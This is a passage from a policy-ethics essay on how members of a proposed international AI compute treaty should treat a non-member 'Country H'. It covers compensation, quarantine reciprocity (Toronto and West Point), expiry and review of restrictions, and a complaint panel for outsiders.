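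Members would owe Country H nothing for large training runs it might have carried out, because they have given up such runs themselves. But they shouldn't fix the allowance at 2,000 chips forever. If hospitals in member countries came to use three times as much computing, Country H's hospitals would fall behind the new standard of ordinary care. Members should count only chips that Country H had before they announced any payment. Otherwise a government could buy 20,000 more and claim compensation for those too.

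Country H might object that hosted computing doesn't replace what it lost, because it valued running its own machines. Handfield thinks Nozick's idea of disadvantage is objective, so an independent who loves the thrill of hunting criminals gets no extra compensation for losing it. He defends a similar approach to money and other easily replaced goods, but admits he has no fully satisfactory answer to someone who sincerely values them in an unusual way. David Miller raises a related objection to Nozick, that without an agreed measure of whose methods are reliable, an independent may reasonably think their own are better than the agency's and the payment is too small.

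Country H's fear of depending on members is a better reason to pay it another $70 million a year than its pride in owning computers, which seems a poor one. Members could address that fear by depositing $44 million with a neutral bank, which would release the money to Country H if members cut off the service. Country H could then rent chips elsewhere for a year, provided that at least one supplier outside the members' control had some available.

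Nozick accepts that others may not interfere with a person without consent when no compensation would be adequate, and money can't make up for a death. If Country H's hospitals can't manage without their data centre, members should therefore have the hosted service working before the chips fail, instead of offering to pay bereaved families later.

If Country H began a training run that members had good evidence was dangerous, its government would be more like Nozick's outlaws, and members could stop the run without paying for the lost model. The hospitals' patients would still need treatment, and they would have had no part in the government's decision. A principle from quarantine ethics covers them more clearly than Nozick's does.

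### Reciprocity in Toronto and West Point

Under the principle of reciprocity, a community that asks people to bear a burden for its protection must help them bear it. This duty applies whether or not the people in quarantine turn out to be infectious, and it begins when the quarantine does, since people who can't leave home need food from the first day. The 2003 SARS quarantine in Toronto and the 2014 Ebola cordon around West Point, in Monrovia, show how differently governments have treated the people they confined.

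| | Toronto, 2003 | West Point, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| People confined | About 30,000 | About 75,000 |
| How officials chose them | Possible exposure to SARS | Living in the area |
| Duration | Usually 10 days per person | 10 days |
| Support | Replacement of lost income | Far too little food and other help |
| Enforcement | Mostly voluntary, with 22 detention orders | Soldiers and armed police |
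| What ended it | The end of the incubation period | Unrest and political pressure |

Moore notes that Canada replaced income that people lost in quarantine and prohibited discrimination against them. Taiwan paid a fixed sum. Laura Hawryluck and colleagues surveyed 129 people who had been in quarantine in Toronto and found that about 29% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 31% of depression. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, so those figures may not be typical, but they suggest that payments don't make up for all the harm of quarantine.

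Residents of West Point already distrusted the government. Days before the cordon, a crowd had ransacked an Ebola centre there because it believed officials were bringing sick people into the neighbourhood. Soldiers and police closed the area on 20 August 2014, although WHO had recommended against quarantine. A teenage boy died after security forces opened fire on protesters. Residents bribed soldiers to let them out, and some people hid their symptoms and stayed with relatives, putting them at risk of infection.

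Moore concludes that the cordon didn't control the outbreak, which had already spread beyond West Point, and that residents suffered hunger, lost income and lasting stigma. He argues that they had no moral obligation to comply, because the government had given them so little in return. The cordon lasted less than half of Ebola's 21-day maximum incubation period. Even if nobody had escaped, someone infected on the last day could have left before falling ill.

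The comparison doesn't prove that support produces compliance. Canada was far richer, Toronto's officials confined people they had reason to think were exposed, and most residents had more trust in their government. Any of these could explain why so few people needed detention orders. But support doesn't require a rich government, since outside organisations kept the quarantined village of Sella Kafta in Sierra Leone supplied during the same epidemic.

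Another of Moore's points is easier to apply to Country H. At the start of an outbreak, officials often don't know whether a quarantine will work, but they may already know whether they can carry it out. Liberia lacked the means to trace contacts, monitor residents' health and supply 75,000 people. Members can check their own means in advance. They could move one of Country H's hospitals to hosted computing for a month and see whether its scans still arrived on time. If the trial failed, they would know they weren't ready to let the data centre run down.

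### When there is no incubation period

The word "quarantine" comes from the Italian for forty days, the time ships once had to wait at anchor before unloading in Venice. Rothstein points out that the number was unrelated to the incubation period of plague, which is two to ten days for the bubonic form. A healthy crew waited at least a month too long, but the crew knew when the wait would end, even though the officials who imposed it didn't understand the disease.

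A fixed end date can protect people better than a right of appeal. Ontario law let people challenge a written quarantine order before a provincial board, which had up to 15 days to hold a hearing. A ten-day SARS quarantine could end before the board met. Country H's capacity to build something dangerous doesn't expire, so a restriction that was reasonable in the first year could continue for decades unless someone was required to decide whether it was still needed.

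*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

The paper compares ways of deciding when to relax limits on AI. Anyone can verify that a fixed period has ended, but that doesn't show the danger has passed, and companies can prepare in advance to race once it ends. A council of experts could assess the danger, but governments might disagree with its judgement, and companies that wanted the limits lifted or kept would try to influence it. The author recommends a fixed period, at the end of which an organisation founded at the start would set conditions for safe development.

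That recommendation concerns limits that members accept for themselves, but combining an expiry date with an expert judgement would work well for a holdout too. Members could let each restriction on Country H expire after six months unless a panel renewed it. The panel would use a release condition that members had published beforehand to judge whether the danger that justified the restriction still existed. "Slow connections are in place, and inspectors from a neutral country check them every month" would be a better condition than "Country H has peaceful intentions", because people can see whether the first is met and no inspector could confirm the second.

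The default matters most when the reviewers disagree. If a restriction continues until every council member agrees to lift it, one government can keep it in place forever, perhaps to protect its own companies. The UN embargo on Iraq was so hard to end because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto its removal. If a restriction lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, one ally of Country H can end it while the danger remains. A majority vote avoids both vetoes, provided that no government can appoint most of the panel.

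Setting the first review at six months is a judgement, but the losses from a longer wait are easy to estimate. If Country H loses 400 chips a year, it will have lost about 200 by the first review, and a favourable decision would let it replace them. Either side should also be able to ask for an earlier review when something important changes, for example if Country H finishes installing the slow connections or members discover an order for 20,000 chips.

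### Review and termination in the draft agreement

Some of these safeguards already appear in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A member that uses sabotage or force under Article XII must publish a statement giving its purpose, the activities and equipment it targets, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must also promise to stop once they are met. It can delay the statement for security reasons, which makes sense for a covert operation, but the draft sets no limit on the delay.

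The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or the member that acted decides that the threat has abated. Safeguards against prohibited research might count towards the second condition, so Country H wouldn't necessarily have to give up every chip. But Country H can't require the coalition to certify that the activity has stopped, even if it stopped months ago.

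These rules are much better than those for milder measures. The duty to publish a statement covers only sabotage, seizure and force, so a government imposing sanctions or a visa ban wouldn't have to say when it would stop. The default refusal to sell AI chips to non-parties ends only when they join. The drafters could fix this by applying the rules for sabotage, seizure and force to every restriction on a named country.

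The Executive Council reviews each use of sabotage or force. If it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can call for sanctions against the member responsible or order it to give up AI hardware. The listed penalties don't include repairing Country H's data centre or compensating its patients. The review is also weak because, at first, the council could act only if both the United States and China agreed. If either country attacked Country H by mistake, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

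The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It is stronger here. Its larger council decides most questions by majority, so no single state could stop it from condemning an attack. It would also report its reviews to a conference of all the parties. The attacker would have to persuade other governments, though an outsider still might not get a fair hearing.

Neither version lets Country H bring a complaint. Under Article XI, any party may complain, including about the misuse of force, and the accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), another draft, also provides only for disputes between parties. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council may ask a non-party for information before deciding whether to propose an inspection, but the non-party has no right to ask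 the council why it is under suspicion.

Country H could look for a friendly member to complain on its behalf. This might work, since any party can raise a concern, but the member could drop the case in exchange for something else it wanted more. The review conference wouldn't help much either. It meets every three years, the draft guarantees invitations only to parties, and Country H would have lost about half its chips before the first meeting.

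Outsiders can be excluded on the ground that members accept inspections and limits in return for their rights, and Country H has accepted neither. That is a good argument against giving it a vote on the budget or on whom to inspect, but a weaker one against hearing its complaint about a measure aimed at its own data centre. Letting it complain wouldn't make it a member, and the law of treaties already allows parties to give a right to a state outside their agreement.

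### Letting outsiders challenge restrictions

The UN Security Council has allowed something similar for people it suspects of links with al-Qaeda. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to whom people on the sanctions list could apply directly, without needing a government to act for them. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, they come off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep them on or one member refers the case to the Council. Dozens of people have left the list this way. A permanent member can still keep someone on the list, but only by referring the case to the Council and vetoing the removal.

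A panel for outsiders could work the same way. Country H would get a written summary of the case against it and a chance to reply. It could show, for example, that a rise in power use came from a new cooling system, or that members had counted broken chips as working ones. It could also ask the panel to confirm that it had met the release condition, and to decide whether hosted computing had replaced what its hospitals lost. A state that can clear its name without joining also has a reason to share evidence it might otherwise withhold.

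Hearings take time, and the ombudsperson's process usually lasts six months or more. At the speed assumed earlier, Country H could finish a prohibited training run in two weeks. Members could deal with this by matching the timing of the hearing to the measure:

- For a chip ban, members could stop sales at once and hear Country H within a month. The delay would cost it about 33 replacement chips, while a month's warning might let it stockpile thousands.
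- For a suspicious training run, they could demand an immediate pause and hold the hearing within five days.
- For an attack on the data centre, they should hear Country H first unless the run would finish before a hearing could take place, because nobody can undo the attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues chose their short deadlines hoping that members would wait for a ruling before using force. Giving Country H the same five days therefore wouldn't delay members much if they followed the draft's timetable. A complaint shouldn't suspend a restriction automatically, or Country H could complain repeatedly to delay enforcement. The panel could suspend a restriction when the harm to patients was serious and the evidence of danger was weak.

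Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a fair hearing. If members learned about a hidden training run from an engineer inside Country H, disclosing the evidence could get the engineer killed. Disclosing satellite images might show Country H how to hide its next building. Britain deals with similar cases by appointing lawyers with security clearance, who can see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. The lawyers generally can't discuss the evidence with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation only that person could give.

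Members could reduce this problem by giving Country H the substance of the accusation without the source. If they told it that it had run 1,500 chips continuously from 3 to 20 March, for example, it could produce its records without learning who the informant was. Sometimes even this would expose the informant. The panel might then have to accept secret evidence for a short, reversible measure, such as a pause, but it should require more disclosure before approving a ban that could last for years.

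Governments also tend to claim more secrecy than they need. When Bank Mellat challenged its exclusion from the British financial sector, the UK Supreme Court reluctantly held a closed session to look at secret material, and said afterwards that there had been no point. A panel with its own access to the evidence could check such claims before they deprive Country H of a fair hearing. Members would have to trust a few outsiders with some of their intelligence. If they refuse to share the most sensitive reports, the panel should decide without them, even if this sometimes means lifting a restriction that members privately have good reason to keep.
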